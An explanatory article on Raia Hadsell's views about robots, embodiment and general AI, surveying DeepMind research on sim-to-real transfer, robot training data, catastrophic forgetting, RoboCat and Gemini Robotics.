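# Raia Hadsell on robots, embodiment and the path to general AI

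## What has Raia Hadsell said about robots and general AI?

Raia Hadsell is a computer scientist and a Vice President of Research at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial intelligence laboratory. She has spent much of her career working on robots and formerly led DeepMind's robotics research. DeepMind's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Researchers have long argued over whether reaching AGI requires robots. Hadsell has addressed the question, directly or indirectly, in many lectures, interviews and podcasts, and her statements are narrower than DeepMind's publicity might suggest.

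### From off-road robots to Frontier AI

Hadsell earned her first degree in religion and philosophy at Reed College, according to a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. She did her doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for image recognition, and her thesis on long-range vision for off-road robots won a prize. After posts at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and the research institute SRI International, she joined DeepMind in early 2014, just after Google bought it. She was still a senior research scientist there in 2017. CERN, the European physics laboratory, later introduced her as Director of Robotics, and a second MIT Technology Review biography, from about 2022, lists her as Senior Director of Research and Robotics.

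Her role had moved beyond robotics by May 2024. TechCrunch's *Google DeepMind's robotics head on general purpose robots, generative AI* (2023) used "robotics head" to refer to Vincent Vanhoucke. Six months later, in *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Hadsell (2024) introduced herself as the Vice President who oversaw strategy for DeepMind's exploratory research. She now co-leads its Frontier AI unit, where robots are one subject among many.

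### What counts as general, and what counts as a body

Kahn (2021), in *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?*, contrasted AGI, a single piece of software that can handle multiple tasks, with narrow AI, which does one specific task well. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. Neither definition makes clear whether physical skill counts. Folding a shirt, for example, requires hands as well as perception and planning, which seem cognitive.

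An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body, so its actions change what it senses next. When a robot arm nudges a block, for example, the camera image changes. A program that labels photographs is not an embodied agent, because its label for one photograph has no effect on the next.

Kahn's article described DeepMind agents that moved around a three-dimensional game world called XLand, which they saw in first person. By trial and error they learned to carry objects to particular places or hide them from other players, and they then used those skills in games they had not seen before. In *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, a position paper by twenty robotics and machine-learning researchers, Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) reported no consensus on whether such agents have bodies. They defined embodied intelligence as "the purposeful exchange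 of energy and information with a physical environment", and they counted a simulated environment as physical if it enforces physical constraints.

If general AI needs a body, a good simulator may meet that need, provided simulated bodies count. Otherwise, it needs hardware, which is expensive and breaks down.

People who connect robots with AGI also tend to conflate separate claims. Some hold that no system could become generally intelligent without a body. Others argue from the meaning of "general" that a system is not fully general if it cannot cope with the physical world, however well it writes. A more modest claim is that robots are useful for research because they are a demanding test, and work on them exposes what learning methods lack, whether or not the eventual AGI has a body. Roy and colleagues took this last position when they called embodied intelligence a key driver of progress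 in machine learning, rather than just another application of it.

Hadsell has described robots as a test in her own words. The evidence that she sees physical skill as part of generality is only indirect, and comes mostly from a third party's summary of a 2026 talk. She does not claim in any of her quoted remarks or abstracts that a body is necessary.

### The robotics years, 2017 to 2022

Hadsell's early statements about the path to AGI are more about memory than bodies. In the abstract of a talk at Imperial College London, given while she was a senior research scientist, she said that learning a sequence of tasks, and carrying knowledge from one to the next without losing the earlier ones, was a "key obstacle" to human-level intelligence. Researchers call that loss catastrophic forgetting. The same sentence opens the abstract of *Progressive Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper she co-wrote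 with seven colleagues. Her examples of difficult settings were complex outdoor scenes and changing video games, where an agent would have to act and adapt but need not be a robot. At the University of Oxford, she also promised to show how new learning methods could train agents to navigate complex simulated environments.

TEDxExeter's organisers used the word "robot" loosely in their summary of Hadsell's talk *Artificial intelligence, video games and the mysteries of the mind* (2017). They described Hadsell and her colleagues as developing robots that can learn, and added that "their superhuman ability to play video games is just the start", although DeepMind's superhuman game players were programs with no physical body. According to the biography beside the summary, Hadsell joined DeepMind because she felt that her interests in robotics, neural networks and "real world learning systems"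 fitted the agenda of its original team. Robotics was therefore a reason for her to work on AGI, which does not imply that AGI requires robotics.

Two podcasts followed in August 2019. For DeepMind's *AI, Robot* (2019), the presenter Hannah Fry visited the company's robotics laboratory, where robot arms were learning to pick up plastic bricks. In its description, DeepMind emphasised the contrast with science fiction, since the robots had difficulty with a task that people find comparatively easy. DeepMind also said the episode would discuss how to use AI safely in the real world, but Hadsell was one of five guests and DeepMind did not attribute any safety argument to her. The safety reading in the notes came from another guest, Victoria Krakovna. Brain Inspired released *BI 045 Raia Hadsell* (2019), a 77-minute interview, eight days later. The show notes list its topics: robots that learn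 by trial and error, navigation through cities, behaviour that carries over between tasks, challenges specific to "embodied AI", and how much of the work takes inspiration from neuroscience. The list does not include her views on these topics.

Hadsell's fullest direct quotations come from an interview shortly before the pandemic, which IEEE Spectrum published in 2021 in Chivers's article *How DeepMind is Reinventing the Robot*. Chivers reported her concern that robots lack the huge data sets behind other kinds of AI ("This is a problem"), but wrote that forgetting interested her most. Her standard example was the video game Pong. An agent could learn to beat the computer 20 to zero every time, but once the same network was trained on a different game, its Pong performance "will—boop!—go off a cliff". In an UnHerd article about the same visit, Chivers reported her speculation that people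 may remember nothing of their first years because in a young brain "everything is connected and nothing is protected".

Hadsell could show catastrophic forgetting with Pong and another old arcade game, without using a robot, because it is a fault of neural networks in general. A game-playing program can avoid the problem by keeping a separate network for each game, but a machine that has to do many jobs in a changing place cannot. She made a similar point as Director of Robotics, in the abstract of a talk, "Scalable Robot Learning in Rich Environments", which Robohub published. She wrote that researchers mostly measured progress on games and simple physical simulations. As they turned to more complex real-world tasks, forgetting and the need for large amounts of data remained critical problems, "particularly for robotic domains". This is the clearest statement of the view that robots expose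 what learning methods lack, but the abstract does not claim that a system must have a body to be intelligent.

Semafor's *DeepMind deepens push into robotics* (2025) reported that DeepMind's "robotics chief" said in 2021 that the field lagged the rest of AI by ten years. The article did not name the speaker, but it was probably Hadsell, who was head of the robotics laboratory when Chivers met her not long before.

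The strongest language about bodies appeared in February 2022, in the blurb for another episode of DeepMind's podcast, *Let's get physical* (2022), in which Hadsell was again one of five interviewees. The producers wrote that Fry "explores why physical intelligence is a necessary part of intelligence". This is their wording, not Hadsell's, and they were not consistent about it. They opened the same blurb by asking whether you need a body to have intelligence, and in the shorter description on the web page for DeepMind's *The Podcast* they offered only to find out whether a body is "an important part of intelligence", which is a much weaker claim than "necessary".

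Two months later Hadsell gave a public lecture about AGI. In her abstract for the King's College, Cambridge *Alan Turing Lecture* (2022), she wrote that the dream of an AGI that shares human values and solves humanity's hardest problems "is very slowly becoming a reality". She expected the technology to become "increasingly general, adaptable, and interactive" as AGI came closer. This is about the closest she has come in print to describing generality, and she does not mention a body. Her examples of early success were weather forecasting, controlling plasma for nuclear fusion and deciphering ancient texts. She does not mention robots in the abstract, but she wrote afterwards that her lecture had also included some predictions about the future of robotics.

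On 11 July 2022 Hadsell spoke at a seminar at University College London, under the title "Embodied AGI and The Future of Robotics". Of all her titles, this one ties robots to AGI most directly, but it doesn't establish how she thought they were related. World Wide (2022), a listing service for research talks, gave only the date, the length and the four speakers, with no abstract. "Embodied AGI" could mean that AGI must be embodied, but it could equally refer to one kind of AGI among several, or to a research programme that interested her.

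### Beyond language, 2024 to 2026

In the abstract for her 2024 ICLR keynote, subtitled "unexpected truths on the road to AGI", Hadsell promised to look back over twenty years in the field and examine how assumptions about the path to AGI had changed. The abstract does not single out robots or specify the assumptions. In October 2024 she gave a talk in Vienna about overlooked AI breakthroughs in science, using protein structures and hurricanes as the main examples.

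By then her subject was wider than robotics. In a later, undated abstract for *Frontier of Intelligence*, a talk for CERN, Hadsell listed robotics as one of three areas "breaking new ground": the simulated physics of Genie, DeepMind's system for generating interactive worlds; planet-scale models of species and climate; and "the embodied AI of Robotics". The biography with the abstract mentions her work as an AI Ambassador for the UK government, a post she took up in November 2025, so the text probably dates from then or later.

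At a software engineering conference in 2026, Hadsell mentioned robots only in passing, as part of her own history and as one use of simulated environments. AI Engineer's *How Google DeepMind is researching the next Frontier of AI for Gemini* (2026), the organiser's written account, describes her three examples of frontier research not directly about language models: embeddings (numerical representations that let a system match, for example, a picture of a person to a recording of their voice), weather forecasting, and generated worlds. She described her method as a search for "root nodes", unsolved problems whose solution would open up many applications at once.

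She explained the idea behind all this most fully at the 2026 Research and Applied AI Summit (RAAIS). The main written account is Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026), published by the investment firm that organises the summit. The account quotes Hadsell directly only a few times, so the argument below relies on the firm's paraphrase.

Hadsell's thesis is that a large model trained on plenty of data from a complex system learns its underlying regularities. Researchers have done this with language, and the success of chatbots shows how far the approach can go. Weather, biology, synthetic worlds and physical movement are also complex systems, and researchers could apply the same approach to each of them, but Hadsell complained that almost all of the field's attention goes to language. According to Air Street, she expects the next decade of progress to come from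 these other systems and to have little to do with bigger chatbots.

Hadsell also criticized the way most language models write, which is one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, without being able to go back. DeepMind had just released DiffusionGemma, an experimental model that starts from noise and refines a whole block of text over several steps, which lets it correct early mistakes. She gave the example of sudoku, where a solver has to see the whole grid at once.

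Hadsell devoted a section of her RAAIS talk to robots. Air Street reported that she was blunt about how hard robotics remains, and that she described its goal as general-purpose machines that can take on any task a human can do. This is close to the view that physical skill is part of what "general" means, but it does not imply that an AGI needs physical skill, since a general-purpose robot needs it by definition.

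Listing movement alongside weather also changes what is special about robots. In the Robohub abstract, they were the setting where the faults of learning methods caused the most trouble, but in the RAAIS thesis, movement is one more source of patterns. The comparison with weather is hard to reconcile with any claim that intelligence requires a body. DeepMind's weather models learned from four decades of records and never acted on the atmosphere. If a system can come to understand the physical world this way, a body is not the only means of doing so.

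The 2026 talks come closest to making embodiment essential in discussing world models, which predict how an environment changes in response to actions. According to Air Street, DeepMind considers these models central to reaching AGI because they can give agents an unlimited range of worlds to learn in. Those agents would not be robots, but they would be embodied in the broad sense that Roy and colleagues allowed, provided that the generated worlds enforce physical constraints.

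It is hard to tell how far Hadsell's views have changed, rather than just her job. She helps to lead about 1,200 scientists and engineers, according to AI Engineer, so she would naturally talk about more than robots. She had also already used the weather as an example in her 2022 Turing Lecture, when her title still included robotics. It seems more likely that her focus widened gradually.

The wider thesis fits robots less well than its other cases. Air Street ended its account by suggesting that for these richer systems "the data already exists" and researchers have barely begun to build the models. That is true for the weather, but for robots Air Street describes a choice between expensive recordings of people steering machines by hand, physics simulators, and learning straight from internet video, a "prize" no one has yet achieved.

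## Why do robots lack training data, and can simulation supply it?

Robots have no equivalent of the internet text that trains a chatbot. A robot has to produce its own data by moving, and that takes time. Chivers wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a computer can play thousands of simulated games of Go in a few minutes, but a robot that needs three seconds to pick up a cup can try only 20 times a minute.

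At that rate, working without a break, one robot would make a million attempts in about 35 days and a billion in about 95 years. Chivers wrote in UnHerd that billions of attempts "would take centuries", which is about right. A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would make a billion attempts in about 35 days. 1,000 real robots could do the same, but somebody would have to buy them, repair them and put the cups back after each attempt.

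Practice also damages robots. Chivers pointed out that an image-recognition system can get its first million pictures wrong without harm, but a two-legged robot that falls over 1,000 times while learning to walk will be badly dented.

The interview took place before the pandemic, and when the article appeared, Hadsell wrote on her website that the research in it might have "a whiff of 2019". The arithmetic is less dated than the research, because picking up a cup still takes a few seconds. In 2021, DeepMind's robotics chief described a ten-year lag, which Semafor attributed partly to data. Semafor added in November 2025 that robots still could not reliably do basic household tasks.

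### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the training data for robots and vision-language models in a Science Robotics editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or look at everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported set of robot recordings came to about one year. At current rates of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized data set would arrive in 100,000 years.

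Goldberg's 100,000-year figure works better as a ratio than as a forecast. He took the conversion from words and images into years from a post on X by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. To predict a date, he had to assume that robots need as much data as chatbots, and nobody knows whether they do. Developers often build a robot model on top of a vision-language model, so the robot model does not have to learn what a cup looks like from robot data. Goldberg also assumed that collection stays at about one year of recordings per year. If the amount collected doubled annually, the total would pass 100,000 years of recordings in about 17 years.

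Goldberg does not take the date literally either. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and his editorial is about how to get there sooner. He proposes putting robots to work now in narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable, and recording what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. (A seminar notice from MIT's LIDS laboratory gives 200,000 hours, which is about the same.) That is far more than one year, but nearly all of it comes from handling packages, and Goldberg has a commercial interest in the approach.

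Other roboticists disagree about the remedy. According to The Robot Report, a companion article by researchers at MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarised a "heated debate" over whether the field should collect more data or rely on engineering. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published in January 2026, Goldberg again stressed how few good recordings exist of robots handling things.

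### What a physics simulator computes

Hadsell's own research in this period relied on simulation. In *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018), Sünderhauf, Brock, Hadsell and colleagues argued that robots could not simply copy the success of image recognition, because each action a robot takes affects what happens next, and a fixed data set cannot cover that. They looked instead to reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal. It needs so many trials that most have to happen in simulation.

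A physics simulator such as MuJoCo starts from a description of the robot and its surroundings: the shape and mass of each part, and how the joints connect them. It then advances time in small steps, typically a few thousandths of a second. At each step it solves an equation of motion:

M(q)·a + c(q, v) = τ + Jᵀf

q, v and a are the positions, velocities and accelerations of the joints. M describes how strongly the robot's mass resists acceleration, and c combines gravity with the forces that come from the robot's own motion. τ is the turning force from the motors, f is the contact force where the robot touches something, and Jᵀ converts that force into its effect on each joint. The simulator works out a and f together, updates the positions and velocities, and repeats. If the robot uses a camera, the simulator also draws what the camera would see.

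Each part of the simulation can be wrong. Contact forces depend on friction, which varies with tiny surface irregularities, and on slight bending of the materials. Goldberg noted that an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Real motors do not deliver exactly the force requested, and real sensors and computers introduce delays that the equation leaves out unless somebody adds them. The simulated image also never quite matches the camera's.

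Researchers call the move from simulator to physical robot sim-to-real transfer. Goldberg thinks it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but badly for manipulation, where contacts are precise and keep changing. Hadsell's two main papers on the subject fit this pattern fairly well.

### Reaching for a target

In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) taught a robot arm to reach for a coloured target. Hadsell was the last of the six authors. The policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot senses into its next action, received only a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. It could turn each of nine joints forwards or backwards at a fixed speed, or keep it still. It earned a point for each step on which the palm was within 10 centimetres of the target, for up to 50 steps, and a good policy scored over 30.

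In MuJoCo, the network needed about 50 million steps, or more than a million attempts, to learn this. A cluster of computers ran them in 24 hours. Rusu and colleagues calculated that the real arm would have needed 53 days of continuous training. That estimate looks optimistic, because their sessions on the arm ran at about 60,000 steps in four hours, and at that pace 50 million steps would take nearly 140 days.

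They then froze the trained network, so that nothing could alter it, and added a second, much smaller one beside it. They called each network a column. Every layer of the new column took input from its own previous layer and also from the previous layer of the frozen one:

h⁽²⁾ᵢ = f(W·h⁽²⁾ᵢ₋₁ + U·h⁽¹⁾ᵢ₋₁)

The h terms are the outputs of successive layers, with the column number in brackets, and f is a function that sets negative values to zero. Training on the real arm adjusted W and U. The new column could therefore reuse what the first had learned about arms and targets, ignore it, or correct it for how real camera images look. The first column stayed unchanged. Hadsell and her colleagues had originally designed these progressive networks to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

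An arm moving at random almost never earns a reward, so the team set the second column's starting weights so that it initially acted exactly as the simulated policy did. After about 60,000 steps on the real arm, it scored 34 points. A network trained from scratch on the real arm scored nothing in the same time. Adding a column also worked better than the usual method, which is to continue training the network from simulation on the real arm.

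Training took only roughly one step on the real arm for every 800 in simulation. The group also had a motor drag the target across the table. A second column trained directly on this moving target took about four hours to master it. When the second column had instead learned the stationary task on the real arm, a third column mastered the moving target almost at once.

However, the task was easy to simulate. The simulated arm moved much like the real one, and the obvious differences were visual. The arm never had to hold anything, and touching the table ended the attempt. Rusu and colleagues showed that a network can transfer from simulation to a real robot despite differences in appearance, but their experiment barely tested physical contact.

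### Soccer without real practice

The later study used no real-world training data. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues trained a 51-centimetre-tall humanoid robot to play one-against-one soccer. Science Robotics published the final version in April 2024. Hadsell was one of three project supervisors among 28 authors.

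Haarnoja and colleagues first trained one policy to get up from the floor and another to score against an untrained opponent, which soon fell over. They then combined the two in a single policy, which improved by playing earlier copies of itself. Without the separate training, the simulated robots found poor solutions. Some rolled to the ball and knocked it in with a leg, and others learned to stand up and then did nothing.

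To prepare the policy for real robots, the group deliberately varied the simulation, a method called domain randomisation. In each episode they changed the friction of the floor, shifted the joint angles by up to 2.9 degrees, attached up to half a kilogram to the robot's body and delayed its sensor readings by 10 to 50 milliseconds. They also shoved it every few seconds. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to cope with the real robot, which is in effect one more variation. Policies trained without these variations fell over every step or two on the physical robots and could not score.

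The group tested the final policy by giving the robot ten seconds to get up and score. It succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts (70%) in simulation and 29 of 50 (58%) in reality. With only 50 attempts each, that difference could be due to chance. The physical robot took longer to get up than the simulated one (0.93 seconds against 0.73) but walked slightly faster. It also walked nearly three times as fast as it did under the manufacturer's hand-written controller, which the group had tuned.

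The robots succeeded partly because fourteen cameras around the pitch supplied the positions of the ball and the players, so the policy did not have to interpret images from the robot's own camera. The group had done only preliminary work on playing by sight. They also had to add rules against behaviour that worked only in simulation. Simulated robots learned to lean forward to walk faster, but real ones often fell on their faces when they did this. Hard kicks broke the gears in the robots' knees until the group added a penalty for kicking too hard.

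One remaining weakness was that Haarnoja and colleagues had modelled the motors as ideal devices. The behaviour was so sensitive to battery charge that a robot could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time. They suggested that mixing in real data might improve transfer. Even so, the results are strong evidence that simulation can replace real practice for walking, turning and kicking, at least on a small robot in a known room.

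### Generated worlds

By 2026 Hadsell was talking about a different kind of simulator. The sources of robot data in her RAAIS talk included teleoperation (people steering robots remotely), physics simulators and internet video, the most sought-after. According to Goldberg's editorial, YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can yet reliably recover precise finger and object movements from it.

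World models have joined this list. Air Street Press reports that they can now generate interaction data good enough to train a robot model, and paraphrases Hadsell as saying that you cannot tell real robot logs from simulated ones. It gives no details of who tried to tell them apart, or how. The claim could mean that a person watching the recordings cannot see the difference, or that a robot learns equally well from either, which would be far more important. Goldberg's complaint about simulated data is that it can look realistic while the physics is wrong.

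Genie 3, DeepMind's best-known world model, generates worlds that a user can walk, ski or fly through and that stay consistent for a few minutes, according to AI Engineer's account of Hadsell's other 2026 talk. In one, she ran away from her starting point for a minute and came back to find it unchanged. That could be useful for training a robot to find its way around. But a robot arm needs a model that predicts what happens when a gripper closes on something, and these demonstrations of moving through a place don't show whether Genie 3 can do that.

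A closer test comes from another group at Google DeepMind, which did not include Hadsell. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, on a large set of robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and a series of planned arm positions, the adapted model generated what the robot's four cameras would see. A policy could then act inside the generated video for eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

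The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on a two-armed robot, with tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The whole study included more than 1,600 trials on real hardware. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low.

They also edited the scenes, adding coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and then built the same scenes for real. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, although this is based on only a handful of conditions. A second measure used pairs of conditions that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order. It is calculated by finding the largest real difference in success among each condition's misordered pairs, then averaging across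 conditions. The score was 0.06, where zero means no such errors.

The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble, and the videos suggested why. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot went for a banana instead. The simulator also exposed dangers that would be risky to look for with a real robot and a real person. The simulated robot touched a nearby human hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still inside when asked to shut it. The researchers reproduced both failures with real props.

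So the simulator was good at testing policies. Training them is harder, and the study did not attempt it. A simulator can rank policies correctly even if it scores them all too low, but a policy trained on inaccurately simulated contact may learn the wrong grip. Choromanski and colleagues reported that contact was still difficult to simulate, especially with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The researchers had not yet produced consistent scenes lasting a minute or more.

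These results count against a strong reading of Hadsell's claim. If policies fail more often in the generated world than in the real one, the logs from the two worlds differ in some way that matters, even if each video looks convincing. But the study came out six months before her talk and used an older video model, so she may have been describing something better.

Results from outside DeepMind are similarly mixed. *Genie Sim 3.0* (2026), which is unrelated to DeepMind's Genie, describes a simulation platform for humanoid robots that builds varied scenes from written instructions. In its tests, synthetic data could replace real data, but only "under certain conditions". *GeniWorld* (2026) presents a world model for robot arms. Such models commonly take drawings of the robot's skeleton as input to represent its movements, but the paper reports that this often led to "contactless grasping",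 in which the robot picks things up without touching them. The GeniWorld model uses a different visual representation of the robot's actions to avoid this.

### Can anything replace real data?

World models also need robot data. The Veo simulator was trained on a large collection of robot recordings, and the policies it tested were trained on 12 months of teleoperation data from a fleet of robots. Generated data can extend such recordings to new objects and rooms but cannot replace them. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of the field, adds that no training set can realistically cover every possible arrangement of the world. Generated scenes are least reliable when they differ greatly from anything the model has seen, and real recordings of such scenes are often missing.

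Sergey Levine, a robot-learning researcher at Berkeley, goes further and argues that nothing can replace real robot data. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* compares substitutes such as simulation and videos of people to a spork, which works as both a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either. He argues that substitutes help only where they match what the robot will experience. He expects them to become less useful as models improve, because more capable models can better distinguish them from real data. He would still use them, but as a supplement to plenty of real experience.

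Levine's argument depends on the model being able to distinguish generated logs from real ones, which Hadsell reportedly denied. If neither the model nor a human viewer could tell them apart, most of his objection would no longer apply. The obvious experiment is to train one policy on generated logs and another on the same quantity of real ones, then compare them on a physical robot doing a task that involves a lot of contact. Until someone reports such a result, Levine's position seems safer for manipulation. It looks too strong for walking, because the soccer robots learned without any real-world practice.

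## How can one model learn many tasks and control many robots?

Even plenty of data would not have solved catastrophic forgetting, the problem that interested Hadsell most. In her Pong example, according to UnHerd, an agent that had won every game of Pong lost every one after it was trained on Breakout, another old Atari game.

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, called weights. Training it on Breakout changes whichever weights will raise its Breakout score, including those it used to play Pong.

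### Protecting the weights that matter

Hadsell was the last of 14 authors on one proposed remedy. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, started from the fact that a large network can do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. One of those settings is probably close to a good solution for the next task, so the network may not have to move far to learn it. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, has three steps:

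1. Train the network on task A. Call the resulting weights θ*_A.
2. Estimate the importance of each weight to task A, F_i. This is roughly how sharply the error on A would rise if weight i moved. (Formally, it is an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is cheap to calculate even for large networks.)
3. Train on task B, but minimise this total instead of the error on B alone:

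L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B. The sum penalizes moving weights away from their old values, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

Suppose λ is 1 and training on B would move two weights by 0.5 each. Moving the first, which has an importance of 10, adds ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 to the total. Moving the second, which has an importance of 0.1, adds only 0.0125. Moving the first weight is worthwhile only if it cuts the error on B by more than 1.25, but the second can move almost freely.

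Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for the more important weights. A test on handwritten digits showed that the differences in stiffness matter. The group created new tasks by shuffling the pixels of every image in a fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equally stiff springs preserved the first task much better, but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned a long sequence of tasks, and its error rate grew only modestly.

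The harder test used ten Atari games, chosen at random from those this type of agent could play at human level when it learned them separately. The agent trained on one game for a long stretch, moved on to another, and sometimes came back. Scores for each game ranged from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better), so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the agent never learned to play more than one game, so its total stayed below 1. Elastic weight consolidation enabled it to learn several.

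The agent had some help from a store of recent experience for each game, a few parameters specific to each game, and a separate module that identified the current game.

The method also has a drawback, which Chivers explained after visiting Hadsell: as a network learns more tasks, it has fewer free connections left for new ones. An "older" network is therefore more skilled than a "young" one but slower to learn. The formula implies the same, since each new task adds springs and never removes any. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication at the Swiss university EPFL, Loke, Quadri and colleagues found that on image tasks the method greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly less efficient. That is good evidence that the method works on small problems, but according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*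 (2021), a review of the field, its wider applicability was still unresolved.

### Pooling the data instead

Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew that a simpler solution was to mix the data from all the tasks and train on it together, so that the network can find weights that suit every task. They considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the amount of data to store and replay grows with each one. Developers of foundation models, which learn from broad data before they are adapted to particular jobs, found it practical.

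*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) applied this approach to robot arms. Bousmalis, Vezzani and Joy Ortiz led the project. Hadsell was one of its advisers and one of three equal senior authors on the 39-author paper.

RoboCat receives camera images, the positions and speeds of the robot's joints, and a picture of the finished task, such as an apple in a bowl. It converts these into tokens and predicts the tokens of the next action, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Token sequences can vary in length, so one network can control both an arm that needs five numbers per action and one that needs 14.

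The group trained the model on 240 variations of tasks such as stacking, lifting and fitting gears onto pegs, using simulated and real arms of two types, the Sawyer and the Panda. They kept a third type, a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand, for later tests. They used 36 real robots in all.

To teach RoboCat a new task, people steered a robot through it 100 to 1,000 times. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model (trained it further) on these demonstrations and left the copy to practise. A separate network used the camera images to detect whether each attempt had worked. The robot often reset the scene by doing the opposite task, such as taking a gear off its peg before trying again to put it on.

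Failed attempts were useful too. If the robot left the apple beside the bowl, the researchers could use the last image as the goal, which made the recording a successful example of putting an apple beside a bowl. Finally, they added the demonstrations and practice data to the original collection and trained a new general model on all of it. They completed one round of this loop.

### What RoboCat could and could not do

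The clearest before-and-after figures come from a version trained only on stacking and building. Before it saw any demonstrations, its success rate at putting a blue object on a green one with a real Sawyer arm was 0%. After 100 demonstrations it was 82%, and after 500 it was 88%. Gato, an earlier DeepMind agent that could also chat and play Atari games, had reached 60% on the same data. With the KUKA arm, which the model had never controlled, success at lifting a gear rose from 0% to 69%. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is "nearly 80%".)

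The final model had seen more tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned it on jobs that were still new to it, with these results:

| New task | Robot | Success after 500 demonstrations | Success after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a bowl | Panda | 84% | 84% |
| Take fruit out of a bowl | Panda | 64% | 72% |
| Take wooden shapes out of matching holes | Panda | 70% | 82% |
| Put wooden shapes into matching holes | Panda | 6% | 13% |
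| Lift a gear | KUKA | 56% | 86% |

The shapes came from a toddler's toy. The robot often had to turn a piece around before it would fit. Doubling the number of demonstrations barely helped.

Practice did improve the model. In a smaller experiment, the group trained one model with 500 demonstrations of each of four new tasks, and another with the same demonstrations plus the data from practice. The second model did better on all four tasks.

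Learning many tasks together also seems to have improved RoboCat's performance rather than causing forgetting. The full RoboCat did better than the stacking-and-building version on that version's tasks. On a standard stacking test, it averaged 80%, against 79% for earlier models that specialised in stacking.

Some skills remained weak, however. Without fine-tuning, the final model used a real arm to put the blue object on the green one 45% of the time, compared with the 88% that the narrower model had reached as a specialist. It built an inverted pyramid 17% of the time, although people steering the robot succeeded only 52% of the time. All the real robots worked in similar cages in a laboratory, so these figures don't measure how well the model would perform in a kitchen.

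### Solving continual learning, or avoiding it?

RoboCat mostly avoids forgetting earlier tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledged that a copy fine-tuned for a new task "may lose performance on the original training tasks", so they kept the old data and trained again on the whole collection. They also wrote that the model does not learn while the robot is acting. People start and stop the data collection.

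Kirkpatrick and colleagues had set the harder goal of building an agent that could learn tasks one after another, even if tasks might switch without warning and some might not return for a long time. RoboCat's researchers knew which tasks they were adding and could go back to the data for earlier ones whenever they liked.

The difference may not matter much to a company with a data centre. The company can retrain the model every few months and send it to every robot, so each one benefits from what the others did. The difference matters more for a robot that has to learn its owner's kitchen on the spot, without access to the original data. Pooling gives that robot a better starting point but does not let it keep learning safely on its own.

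### A brain and a spine

RoboCat learned mainly from recordings of robots. With Gemini Robotics, Google DeepMind added training data from the internet. The newer models start from Gemini, which has already learned a great deal about objects and language from that data, and they take instructions in words instead of pictures of the finished task.

*Gemini Robotics* (March 2025), the technical report that introduced the family, describes two models based on Gemini 2.0. Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning") interprets the scene. It can find objects, point to the handle of a mug or suggest where to grip something. The other model, Gemini Robotics, is a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns images and instructions into movements.

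After specialised training, the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, scored 71.3% on a test of pointing to parts of objects, compared with 46.1% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash. The VLA could learn short new tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. With further training, it could also fold an origami fox, or control a two-armed robot and a humanoid that were new to it.

According to Air Street Press, Hadsell compared the two models to a brain and a spine in her RAAIS talk. The brain understands and plans, and the spine handles fast, fine movements that should not have to wait for the brain. If someone asks a robot to tidy a room, the reasoning model decides which object to move first, instructs the VLA to move it, checks whether that worked and chooses the next step.

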